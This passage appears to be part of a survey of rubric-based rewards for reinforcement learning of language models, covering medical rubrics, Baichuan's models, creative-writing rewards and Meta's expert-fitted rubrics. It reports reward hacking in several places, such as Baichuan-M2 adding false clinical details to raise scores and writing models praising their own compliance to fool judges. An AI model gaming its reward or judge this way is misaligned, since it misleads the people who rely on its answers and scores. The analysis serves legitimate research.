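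An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq, about five times the reference dose, without any warning could score nearly as much as the short answer with the right dose. If the judge credits the formula, the steps, the patient's values and the remark about the base deficit, the answer scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. A stricter judge might give no credit for the steps, because the original wording of that criterion also mentions the adjusted dose, and the score would then fall to 0.38.

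Finer weights don't solve this. GPT-4o had also given the criteria numerical weights, from 5 for each essential one down to 2 for the optional one. With those weights, the answer without the safe dose gets 17 of the 22 positive points, and the short answer with the dose gets 10. If the other weights in the table stayed the same, each essential criterion would need a weight above 2.4 for the short answer to score higher. Adding up criteria lets several small merits make up for a serious omission, so by September 2026 researchers were proposing other ways to combine criteria.

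Gunjal and colleagues explain in a footnote that pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the weight by meeting them. But they instructed the models to describe the mistake itself, starting with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and to give it a negative weight. The published bicarbonate rubric follows those instructions. If a judge saw that wording and the program applied a weight of +0.9, it would reward answers for making the mistake rather than avoiding it. The researchers may well have reworded the pitfalls before training, but they do not describe that step.

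Negative criteria can confuse a judge even when the weights are right. *Baichuan-M2* found that judges often decided whether an answer was good or bad instead of whether it contained the mistake the criterion described. Using separate prompts for positive and negative criteria made the verdicts more reliable.

### What the training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps with GRPO. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, they trained the same model on Likert scores, with and without a reference answer. They also tried explicit aggregation with the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

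Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. In relative terms, it beat Likert scores without a reference by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which makes sense because a generic list can't include details specific to one prompt, such as the right dose of bicarbonate.

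A further experiment used HealthBench itself, with about 3,500 of its conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. Because HealthBench comes with doctors' criteria, the researchers could compare human-written and model-written rubrics directly:

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| Likert scores | 23.9% |
| Likert scores with a reference answer | 31.7% |
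| Model-written rubrics, without references | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with references | 35.9% |

Expert answers helped much more when they were used for grading than when the model was trained to copy them. One possible reason is that imitation trains the policy to reproduce an expert's exact words, while a reward lets it cover the same points in its own way. HealthBench may also favour longer, more complete replies than a busy doctor would write.

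Human-written rubrics and model-written rubrics with references performed almost equally well, even though the human-written training criteria came from the same benchmark as the test criteria, which should have given them an advantage. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget could ask doctors to write or approve good answers and have a model turn those into criteria. Doctors would still have a role, since clinicians had vetted the ideal answers that come with HealthBench.

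### Which differences hold up

Small differences in these scores mean little, because a gap of 1.3 points can apparently arise without any change to the reward. The paper reports 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another for what appears to be the same set-up, using all the criteria from o3-mini with references, and does not explain the difference.

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" Likert scores with a reference, but the gap between 31.7% and 32.0% is too small to support that claim. Sampling error alone could produce it. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across conversations, an average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 1.1-point lead of model-written over human-written rubrics is also too small to show which is better.

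The 8-point gain from Likert scores to rubrics written without references is much harder to dismiss. Even when Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model about as small as the policy, wrote the rubrics without references, the policy reached 31.9%, still a gain over Likert scores. With rubrics from GPT-4o, also written without references, it reached 34.2%, close to the result with human-written rubrics. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from giving the judge something specific to check, even if no expert wrote it.

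References still helped when the same model wrote both sets of rubrics. When o3-mini wrote them, the score was 35.9% with references and 32.4% without. This is fairly good evidence that references are useful, though a better rubric writer may partly make up for not having them.

The tests of rubric design fit the four requirements less well:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
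| All criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Coverage seems to matter, since training on essential criteria alone lowered the score by 2.3 points. Removing the importance labels raised the score by 1.6 points, which is too little to show that the labels do harm but is no evidence that they help. If these runs used implicit aggregation, as the earlier HealthBench comparison did, the labels were just words in the judge's prompt, and numerical weights might matter more. Removing the pitfalls didn't change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The pitfalls' confusing wording may also have contributed.

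The choice of grader is a bigger concern than any of these gaps, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison. If it tends to credit a criterion whenever an answer mentions the topic, the policy can learn to mention many topics, and its test score will rise too. The policies trained on Likert scores had the same judge, so using it for both doesn't automatically favour rubrics, though HealthBench's rubric format probably does.

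The GPQA-Diamond result is a useful check because the benchmark's questions have known answers, so a judge's preferences can't raise the score much. But the benchmark tests science, and the study has no equally independent check for medicine. Doctors did not compare the trained models' answers, and by mid-2026 other researchers had found rubric scores in medicine rising while answers got worse.

The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. The 12-point difference between Likert scores and the best rubrics was measured by training and testing on conversations from the same benchmark. In a separate comparison, the model-written medical rubrics raised the score from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with Qwen-14B-Instruct.

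Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help a judge recognise the better of two answers. They took 3,027 clinician-approved answers from HealthBench and had the model o3 make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle medical error. People then checked that the altered answers were worse. Judges of every size picked the original more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved the most.

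The rubrics written with references did best in this test, but they had an advantage because they presumably drew on the same clinician-approved answers that counted as correct. A judge using such a rubric is partly checking whether an answer has the same content as the approved one. The rubrics written without references are a fairer test, and they also beat Likert scores.

### Getting more rubrics from less expert time

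Clinician-approved answers are scarce, so a developer who needs tens of thousands of rubrics may have to do without them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced about 110,000 rubrics without any human writers. A little over a quarter are medical, and the rest cover science, writing, chat and following instructions. The process has three stages:

1. A model reads a question and a sample answer and writes criteria, following general principles such as clarity. The sample answer helps to prevent vague criteria that would fit almost any question.
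2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write criteria for the same question. A model then merges the lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model studies two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For a programming task, a check that the code is correct might become a check that it handles unusual inputs efficiently.

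The last stage matters for training because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets full marks. Even Qwen3-235B, a large model, averages about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, so a smaller policy has plenty of room to improve.

Li and colleagues tested their process on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Qwen3-14B scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with the original rubrics and 62.1 when trained with new ones for the same questions. The gain therefore came from the rubrics, but it is less clear what made the new ones better. Stronger models wrote them, and RubricHub's medical rubrics average over 30 criteria, compared with 7.5 in the original set. HealthBench rewards replies that cover many points, so training with longer rubrics may raise the score more than it helps patients.

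They trained their best version of Qwen3-14B first to imitate the highest-scoring answers from several models and then with rubric rewards. It scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 46.7 for the official version (without extended reasoning) and 67.2 for GPT-5. The lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much, because the GPT-5 score comes from OpenAI and results can vary between teams. Baichuan-M2, for example, scores 60.1 according to its developers and 58.8 according to Li and colleagues.

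The gain over the official version is too large to explain this way. The trained model also scored 83.2 on a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, where GPT-5 scored 80.0. But rubric training did not make a 14-billion-parameter model equal to GPT-5 in general. The version Li and colleagues trained for science scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.7 for GPT-5.

Another way to save expert time is to have experts grade only a small number of examples. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the search results answered the question, and explained their grades.

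The researchers turned those explanations into four weighted criteria: preserving what the user wants to know (0.35), keeping key names and numbers (0.25), adding specific terms (0.25) and writing a clean query (0.15). Before training, they checked that a judge using this rubric ranked rewrites in the order the experts preferred. The judge could then grade rewrites for about 79,000 training questions.

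The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results. Without any rewriting, an answer appeared in the top three results for 71.9% of questions. Training on the automatic measure alone did not change this, while adding the rubric raised it to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight. Two judges without access to the rubric also rated the final answers higher. When the system used the top three results, their average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains are modest, but they appeared at all three rubric weights.

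Part of the argument for such rewards is that a simple pass-or-fail reward often gives every answer in a group the same score. If each answer has probability p of passing, the chance that all G answers tie is:

chance of a tie = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.1 and eight answers, the chance that all eight get the same score is 43%. Ties were even more common in practice. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in score for GRPO to learn from, compared with about 44% for the combined reward. The automatic measure alone reached 41%, so the experts' criteria added few new differences between answers and helped mainly by rewarding the right things.

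Bansal and colleagues expect the method to carry over to law and medicine. That seems optimistic for medicine, at least with so few examples. One rubric is enough for search queries because the task is the same every time. Each medical question needs different facts, which is probably why the generic rubric did poorly in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so it did not test the method on specialist material even in finance.

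### Baichuan's medical models

The Chinese company Baichuan used both experts and models to write rubrics for Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025. Medical experts first listed what to assess, and a model proposed criteria for each case. Clinical experts chose the suitable criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Models expanded this set, and Baichuan trained a separate model on the expanded set to write new rubrics. That model could also write rubrics during a simulated consultation, based on what the patient had said so far.

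*Baichuan-M2* reports that on 100 cases, the generated rubrics agreed with the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. This measure is generous because GPT-4.1, which did the matching, counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same dimension. Two criteria about treatment might match even if they called for different drugs. The figure is some evidence that the generator picks the right kinds of things to assess, but little evidence that the medical details are correct.

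Training started with tasks that have definite answers, moved on to rubric rewards for single replies, and ended with simulated patients. The developers noticed that rubric rewards made the policy try to cover everything, so they added a bonus for short answers:

length bonus = 4 / √(answer length)

An answer of 400 tokens would earn a bonus of 0.2, and one of 1,600 tokens would earn 0.1. The bonus applies only to answers with rubric scores near the top of their group, and only when the group as a whole is doing well. Without those conditions, the policy could increase its reward just by writing less. On a sample of HealthBench conversations, answers became shorter while scores kept rising.

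Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard. According to its developers, GPT-5 was the only other model above 32 at the time. They also had medical experts compare Baichuan-M2's answers with those of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, its diagnosis in 43%, its treatment in 37% and its handling of safety in 34%. The developers say the experts preferred it more often than gpt-oss-120B even in treatment and safety, which implies that many evaluations ended in ties.

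This expert comparison is valuable because it does not depend on a model judge. The advantage was largest in readability and structure, and smallest in safety. The comparison can't show how much rubric training contributed to that advantage, though, because the two models differ in many other ways, including how closely they follow Chinese guidelines.

The next model, Baichuan-M3, kept the signed weights. Dou, Yang and colleagues, in *Baichuan-M3* (2026), give the formula:

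reward = (sum of the weights of criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of all weights, ignoring signs

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 8 and 4 and a mistake worth −6. An answer that meets only the first criterion and avoids the mistake scores (8 + 6)/18, or 0.78. If it makes the mistake, it scores (8 − 6 + 6)/18, or 0.44. Subtracting the negative weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The reward is the same as if avoiding the mistake were a criterion worth 6, but the judge's question can no longer contradict the sign of the weight.

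The developers also acknowledged that Baichuan-M2's rubric rewards had been very prone to reward hacking. Once the policy met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could raise its score slightly, some of them false. For Baichuan-M3, they added a second check. One model splits each answer into separate factual claims, and another searches medical sources and marks each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

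The penalty for refuted and uncertain claims depends on the rubric score. It is close to zero below 0.75, reaches half strength at 0.85 and is almost at full strength above 0.95. Suppose a tenth of an answer's claims, weighted by importance, are refuted or uncertain. With a rubric score of 0.80, the final reward is about 0.79. Raising the rubric score to 0.90 raises the final reward only to about 0.81, so meeting more criteria adds little unless the answer also contains fewer refuted or uncertain claims. The developers chose this design so that the policy would learn to reason well before the penalty made it cautious. The drawback is that false claims barely lower the reward for a mediocre answer.

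The fact check made a large difference:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the fact reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

A developer looking only at HealthBench would have chosen the version without the fact reward, although it made nearly twice as many refuted claims. Doctors' lists of what a good reply should include can't cover every false statement that a model might add. The true improvement may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the test used a stricter version of the fact-checking system from training. The model could have learned to avoid claims that this system tends to reject, whether or not they were false.

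Baichuan also compared the new model with doctors on its own benchmark of 303 simulated consultations. In the part on questioning the patient, Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9, more than 20 points above attending physicians with at least five years' experience. Each case had a checklist of about 29 items to ask about. An experienced doctor may skip many of them after reaching a likely diagnosis, so the model's lead is better evidence of thoroughness than of clinical skill.

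*Baichuan-M4* (2026) describes the June 2026 version, which was trained with rewards for key moments in a consultation, such as spotting a risk in time. A bonus for needing fewer turns applies only if the medical quality is high enough, so that the policy doesn't skip important questions to finish sooner. The reported hallucination rate is 3.3%, compared with 3.5% for Baichuan-M3, which is hardly an improvement if both figures use the same measure. The company intends the model to be used under a physician's supervision and warns against using it directly for final diagnoses, prescriptions or emergency decisions.

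## 2025 and 2026: rewards for writing

Nobody can list the merits of a short story in advance, whereas the rubric for the bicarbonate question could name the right dose before any model had answered. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from LitBench, their collection of Reddit stories, to see why readers had preferred the winners, and often found an unexpected twist or a good joke. In one story, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents through absurd politeness. A criterion that rewarded any unexpected twist would credit many bad ones, while one that required a polite tyrant would make later stories predictable.

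A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect repetition across stories. If every story opens in the rain and ends on a quiet revelation, training has failed, even if each story would have been fine on its own. Repetition is mostly not a problem in medicine, where training has worked if every answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq.

Competent readers also disagree. Two people rated stories for *POLARIS* after practising on eight examples, and their weighted kappa for overall quality was only 0.36. Some test sets leave out cases on which readers disagree. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes one, WritingPreferenceBench, for which 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common scale. Its developers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better one. A judge can therefore do well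 on this test set and still be useless for texts that readers disagree about.

However, Fein and colleagues cite psychology studies in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poetry and prose. This suggests that taste is partly consistent, so a model could learn something from it, but it is hard to turn into a reward.

### Learning from readers' choices

One approach is to skip the criteria and train a reward model to predict which story readers will prefer. LitBench has 43,827 pairs for this, all human-written and separate from its test pairs. The labels are upvotes, which also depend on timing and length, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs:

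- Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%.
- The winner had to be the newer story, so that it hadn't simply had longer to collect votes.
- Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. When trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no length balancing, it reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story. The same model did better than in either of these runs when trained on the much smaller filtered set.

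| Judge of LitBench pairs | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on LitBench (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | 73% |
| Trained judge that reasons before choosing | 72% |
| Small open models, without special training | 56–60% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and 46 crowdworkers compared them. The crowdworkers generally preferred the stories the model had picked as best. But telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is fairly easy, whereas GRPO requires ranking stories that may be very similar. LitBench is still used to test judges, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026).

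In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing judge, at 66.3%, and several reward models did worse than guessing. Existing reward models also tended to prefer machine-written stories to human ones, which is a problem if the reward is meant to make models write more like people.

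A reward model can also work well on one kind of writing and fail on another. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), nine experienced writers preferred the revisions chosen by the paper's reward model 66% of the time. The same model scored 24.0% on the *StoryAlign* test, about the same as guessing.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs. They started from Qwen3-8B, which scored 53.5% as a judge, and the trained model scored 75.0%. Much of the "human preference" behind this gain came from models. Four language models ranked most of the test stories before people checked the result, and people did the ranking themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. In the training data, about 6,000 pairs used readership figures, another 30,000 compared a human story with a deliberately damaged rewrite, and 10,000 compared two machine continuations, one of them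 by a model that had seen the author's own continuation. In the remaining pairs, more than half of the total, a language model picked the better of two stories.

Xia and colleagues turned to continuation pairs after an experiment failed. They had paired human stories with machine ones, and the reward model quickly learned to tell them apart but then performed poorly. They blame the large gap in quality and the surface differences. A reward model that can recognise human writing by its punctuation can do so without learning what makes the writing good, and the same concern applies to Meta's work below.

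### Using a judge as the reward

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Writing-Zero* that writing models trained with ordinary reward models learn to add a long explanation of how perfectly their text meets the request, even when it does not. To counter this, the Alibaba team used a judge that compares two texts. The judge writes down principles suited to the request, criticises both texts, and gives each a score from 0 to 10.

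Jia and colleagues built the judge from Qwen3-32B-Base. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote example critiques for 1,000 pairs of texts, judging each pair in both orders. It gave the higher score to the text that came first about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude got right in both orders. After learning from the critiques of these pairs, the judge trained with GRPO on a reward for agreeing with known preferences.

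Comparing every pair of answers in a group would take too many calls, so the researchers pick one answer at random as the reference and compare the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise, and the method uses this number directly as the advantage. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference can't become a huge advantage as it can in GRPO. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

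The policy also started from Qwen3-32B-Base, without first being trained on example answers. Jia and colleagues report steadier improvement and less reward hacking than with an ordinary reward model. Their training curves plot scores from another reward model, though, so the curves are weak evidence of what readers would think. Because the judge and the policy share a base model, they may also favor the same kinds of writing.

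*POLARIS* used a more conventional rubric, and its developers did ask people. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 prompts, each paired with a human-written story from a published anthology. Gemini 3 Flash judged the model's stories during training, and the run cost just under $500.

The rubric has six positive dimensions: following the prompt, plot and pacing, character, voice, scene-setting, and emotional and thematic depth. Together they are worth up to 100 points. Ten negative dimensions can take away up to 151 points for faults such as incoherence, over-explanation and weak dialogue. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric missed:

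story score = positive points − negative points + bonus − extra penalty

Three of the negative dimensions came from comparing machine stories with human ones. Two penalise stock phrases and predictable plots. The developers added the third, for overwrought language, after they saw models trained towards the positive dimensions produce it. This is a sensible way to write criteria for fiction, because people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than what would make one good. But the list will always lag behind the policy's faults, because developers can add a fault only after they notice it.

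The penalties created a new loophole by inflating the scores of short stories, which have fewer sentences in which to make mistakes. The developers closed it by multiplying the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length. A 1,000-word story written for a 4,000-word request keeps half its reward.

Human stories enter training as an extra member of each GRPO group. The policy writes five stories, and the sixth is the human one from the anthology. The judge scores all six, but only the policy's five determine the mean and standard deviation:

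advantage of human story = α × (its reward − policy mean) / policy standard deviation

The factor α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. Suppose the policy's stories then get rewards of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the human story gets 0.70. The policy's rewards have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.071, so the human story's advantage is 0.4 × 2.83, or 1.13. The policy's best story has an advantage of 1.41, so training pushes the policy towards that story and, a little less strongly, towards the human one. If the policy's five rewards were closer together, the standard deviation would be smaller and the human story's advantage would be larger.

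GPT-5.4, which took no part in training, graded stories for 180 new prompts with the same rubric:

| Writer | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, imitating the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| *POLARIS* | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |
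| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO with the rubric. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest requests, but with only one run of each kind, the 2.4-point difference may be chance. A model trained to imitate the same stories wrote far too much, and the writing was bad. GPT-5.4 also rated its own stories above those of published authors. Self-preference seems at least as likely an explanation as better writing.

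In the human study, two annotators rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written each. *POLARIS* won 67.5% of comparisons with the original 9B model, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. Against Qwen3.5-27B it won 51.2%, which is a draw, although GPT-5.4's rubric scores on different prompts had put it more than 9 points ahead. The annotators liked the trained model's voice but complained about contradictory details and about heavy, jargon-filled language, which the penalty for overwrought prose had not removed.

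*POLARIS* also came third of 14 models on a public creative-writing ranking, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash judged those comparisons, and the policy had been trained throughout to score well with Gemini 3 Flash. That is a bigger problem than self-preference, which the paper says can't explain the result because Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories lower.

### Rewarding stories that look human

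None of these rewards directly discourages sameness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, added a second model to do that. This model, the discriminator, learns to tell human stories from the policy's, and it keeps learning as the policy changes. The reward multiplies two numbers:

reward = (1 if the story beats a human story, otherwise 0) × discriminator's probability that a human wrote it

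The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was first trained to imitate human stories from the Reddit forum that LitBench draws on. In the training that followed, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the policy's story was better than a human's for the same prompt.

The multiplication discourages sameness because an ideal discriminator compares how common a feature is in each group:

probability of human = human frequency / (human frequency + policy frequency)

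Suppose the discriminator judged stories by tone alone. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous, an ominous story scores 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A tone found in 20% of human stories but only 5% of the policy's scores 0.80. The policy therefore gets more reward for tones it underuses than for those it overuses, until the frequencies match and every tone scores 0.5. An ordinary rubric can't make this adjustment because its weights don't depend on the policy's recent writing.

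When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the judge's choices alone, more than half of its stories became ominous, compared with about 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with any other method. Raising the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model helped somewhat, but even at the strongest setting, the stories were less like human ones than those produced by training with the discriminator.

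When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone. This fits what Xia and colleagues found with their reward model, since a model used to identify human writing relies on the easiest clue available.

For the final test, GPT-5.5 compared the trained policy's stories with human ones for 200 prompts. The win rate rose from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, so encouraging variety lowered it only a little. The finding that the stories stayed varied is based on GPT-5.5's labels for each story's genre, tone, pacing and other features. Human readers might well prefer the more varied collection, but only a model evaluated the stories in this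 experiment.

### Meta's rubrics fitted to expert writing

In that test, the judge still preferred the human story 78% of the time, possibly because the policy was a small 2024 model. When stronger models do the writing, judges can prefer the machine's text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders, and preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

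Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing the rubrics, the machine's section scored higher than the human author's every time, apparently because these rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model can satisfy such a list by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while the human author loses points for deliberately leaving things out.

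Li and colleagues, who work at Meta and are not the *RubricHub* team, took the expert's text as the standard and changed the rubrics until it won. They call the method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics:

1. A model writes a rubric for the missing section, following a general set of instructions, and a judge scores the expert's version and the machine's.
2. A second model sees the scores and the worst failures, and rewrites the instructions to widen the expert's lead. The two steps repeat several times.
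3. The policy trains with GRPO on the resulting rubrics.
4. The process starts again with the improved policy, to find faults that it still has.

In a trial with 13 papers, eight for fitting and five for checking, the expert's average lead on the five went from −4.2 points to +2.76 on a 10-point scale. Most of the change came from marking the machine down. Its score fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the expert's rose only from 3.4 to 5.0. (Those last two figures differ by 2.3, so they probably come from a different round than the best one.)

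The rubrics may end up detecting machine text instead of bad writing. The fitted instructions direct the rubric writer to separate excellent human writing from machine text. They include the rule "Omission Is a Virtue" and forbid methods and exact results in abstracts. Many good abstracts contain both, so some of these rules look like exaggerated opposites of what models do.

There is some evidence that the rubrics also measure quality. Humans led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers, 0.95 on middling ones and 0.37 on poor ones, and there is no obvious reason why rubrics that only detected machine writing would produce that order. But Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, had chosen the 13 "expert" papers as the best-written of 400. In the trial it also wrote the rival sections and the rubrics, and judged the results. If it sorted the other papers by quality too, the check is less independent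 than it appears. The fiction experiment had a better standard, because its rubrics came from novels by Nobel and early Pulitzer winners.

### What training on them achieved

The policy was Qwen3.5-27B, and a much larger Qwen model judged it during training. For the test, GPT-5.6 applied three sets of fitted rubrics, with scores scaled so that the human original gets 10. The policy trained on the first set, then on the first two together, but never on the third.

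| Writer of paper sections | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts their model first with 9.6 against 9.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. After one round of training, the policy had gone from well below the experts to above them on the rubrics it trained on, but it had not improved on the third set and had become much worse on the second. Its scores on the training rubrics alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. The second round did better, and its rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on rubrics kept out of training is the best automatic evidence for the method. On those rubrics, the trained model ties with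 Claude Opus 5.5.

The second column is also odd in that both frontier models beat the human original, as did Qwen before any training. Rubrics fitted to expose one model's faults evidently don't always reveal those of other models.

For stories, the policy read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote about the next 300. One round of training raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for Claude Opus 5, but this test used the same kind of rubric as the policy's training. For Wikipedia sections, the policy's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues attribute this weaker result partly to the training judge.

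Simple counts of the story text show a change that the rubric score hides:

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Before training | After training | After training with text statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

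Training doubled the average sentence length, from somewhat too short to much too long. Li and colleagues largely fixed this with a small program that compares 12 such statistics with the human passage and lowers the reward when they are far off. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program, so the judge apparently didn't penalize sentences nearly 60% longer than the human authors'. It seems wasteful to rely on the judge for counting, which it does badly and a program can do, even though a program can't judge a story.

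### Has Meta solved AI slop?

Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, announced the work on 29 September 2026 by writing "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", as Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports. "Slop" is the popular name for fluent, low-quality machine text. The technical report published a month later is more cautious, describing its human studies as small and preliminary and acknowledging that the rubrics may favour Meta's own model.

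The human evidence consists of 38 judgments. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model 19 times. Chance is very unlikely to explain these results. If the judgments are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the win rates are roughly 65% to 99% for papers and 75% to nearly 100% for stories.

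The comparison is the weak point, because it set the trained model only against the same Qwen model before training, never against the expert's text or a frontier model. The readers had also developed the method and knew that it was meant to stop models from cramming a whole paper into one section. They may be excellent judges of their own papers, but they were primed to notice that fault. The result is good evidence that training improved a mid-sized model in ways its developers can see, but it hardly shows that the model writes like an expert.

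The argument also assumes that the expert sections are better than the machine ones the judges preferred, which these studies didn't test. That is plausible, and the LessWrong post *on slop 1* reports a similar gap. In a blind ranking, its author preferred human text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while a model judge did so in 5%, though this is only one person's taste. People can also find slop in human writing, as expert annotators did in a news article shown in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), so matching human writing and avoiding slop are different goals.

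A better test, and an easy one to run, would be to show outside readers the expert's section and the trained model's, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they would rather read. Meta's October report has no such comparison. Until someone runs one, "solved" means that the model scores 9.6 out of 10 on rubrics its developers fitted, in one of the three kinds of writing they tried.

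## Mid-2026: scores rise while answers get worse

After one round of training, Meta's policy scored above the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, while its score on a second set fell. A rising score can mislead because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters to readers. A better judge would help only with the first problem.

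In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study that measures the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, the large collection written by models. Each subject had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The settings were otherwise identical. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic weak judge because it is cheap and was the training judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

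### Checking the judge with a panel

The researchers checked the training judges against a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel never influenced training. It graded the same answers with the same rubrics and weights as the training judge, so any difference between the two scores comes from the judges.

They first compared several possible training judges with the panel's majority verdict, using answers from the untrained policy:

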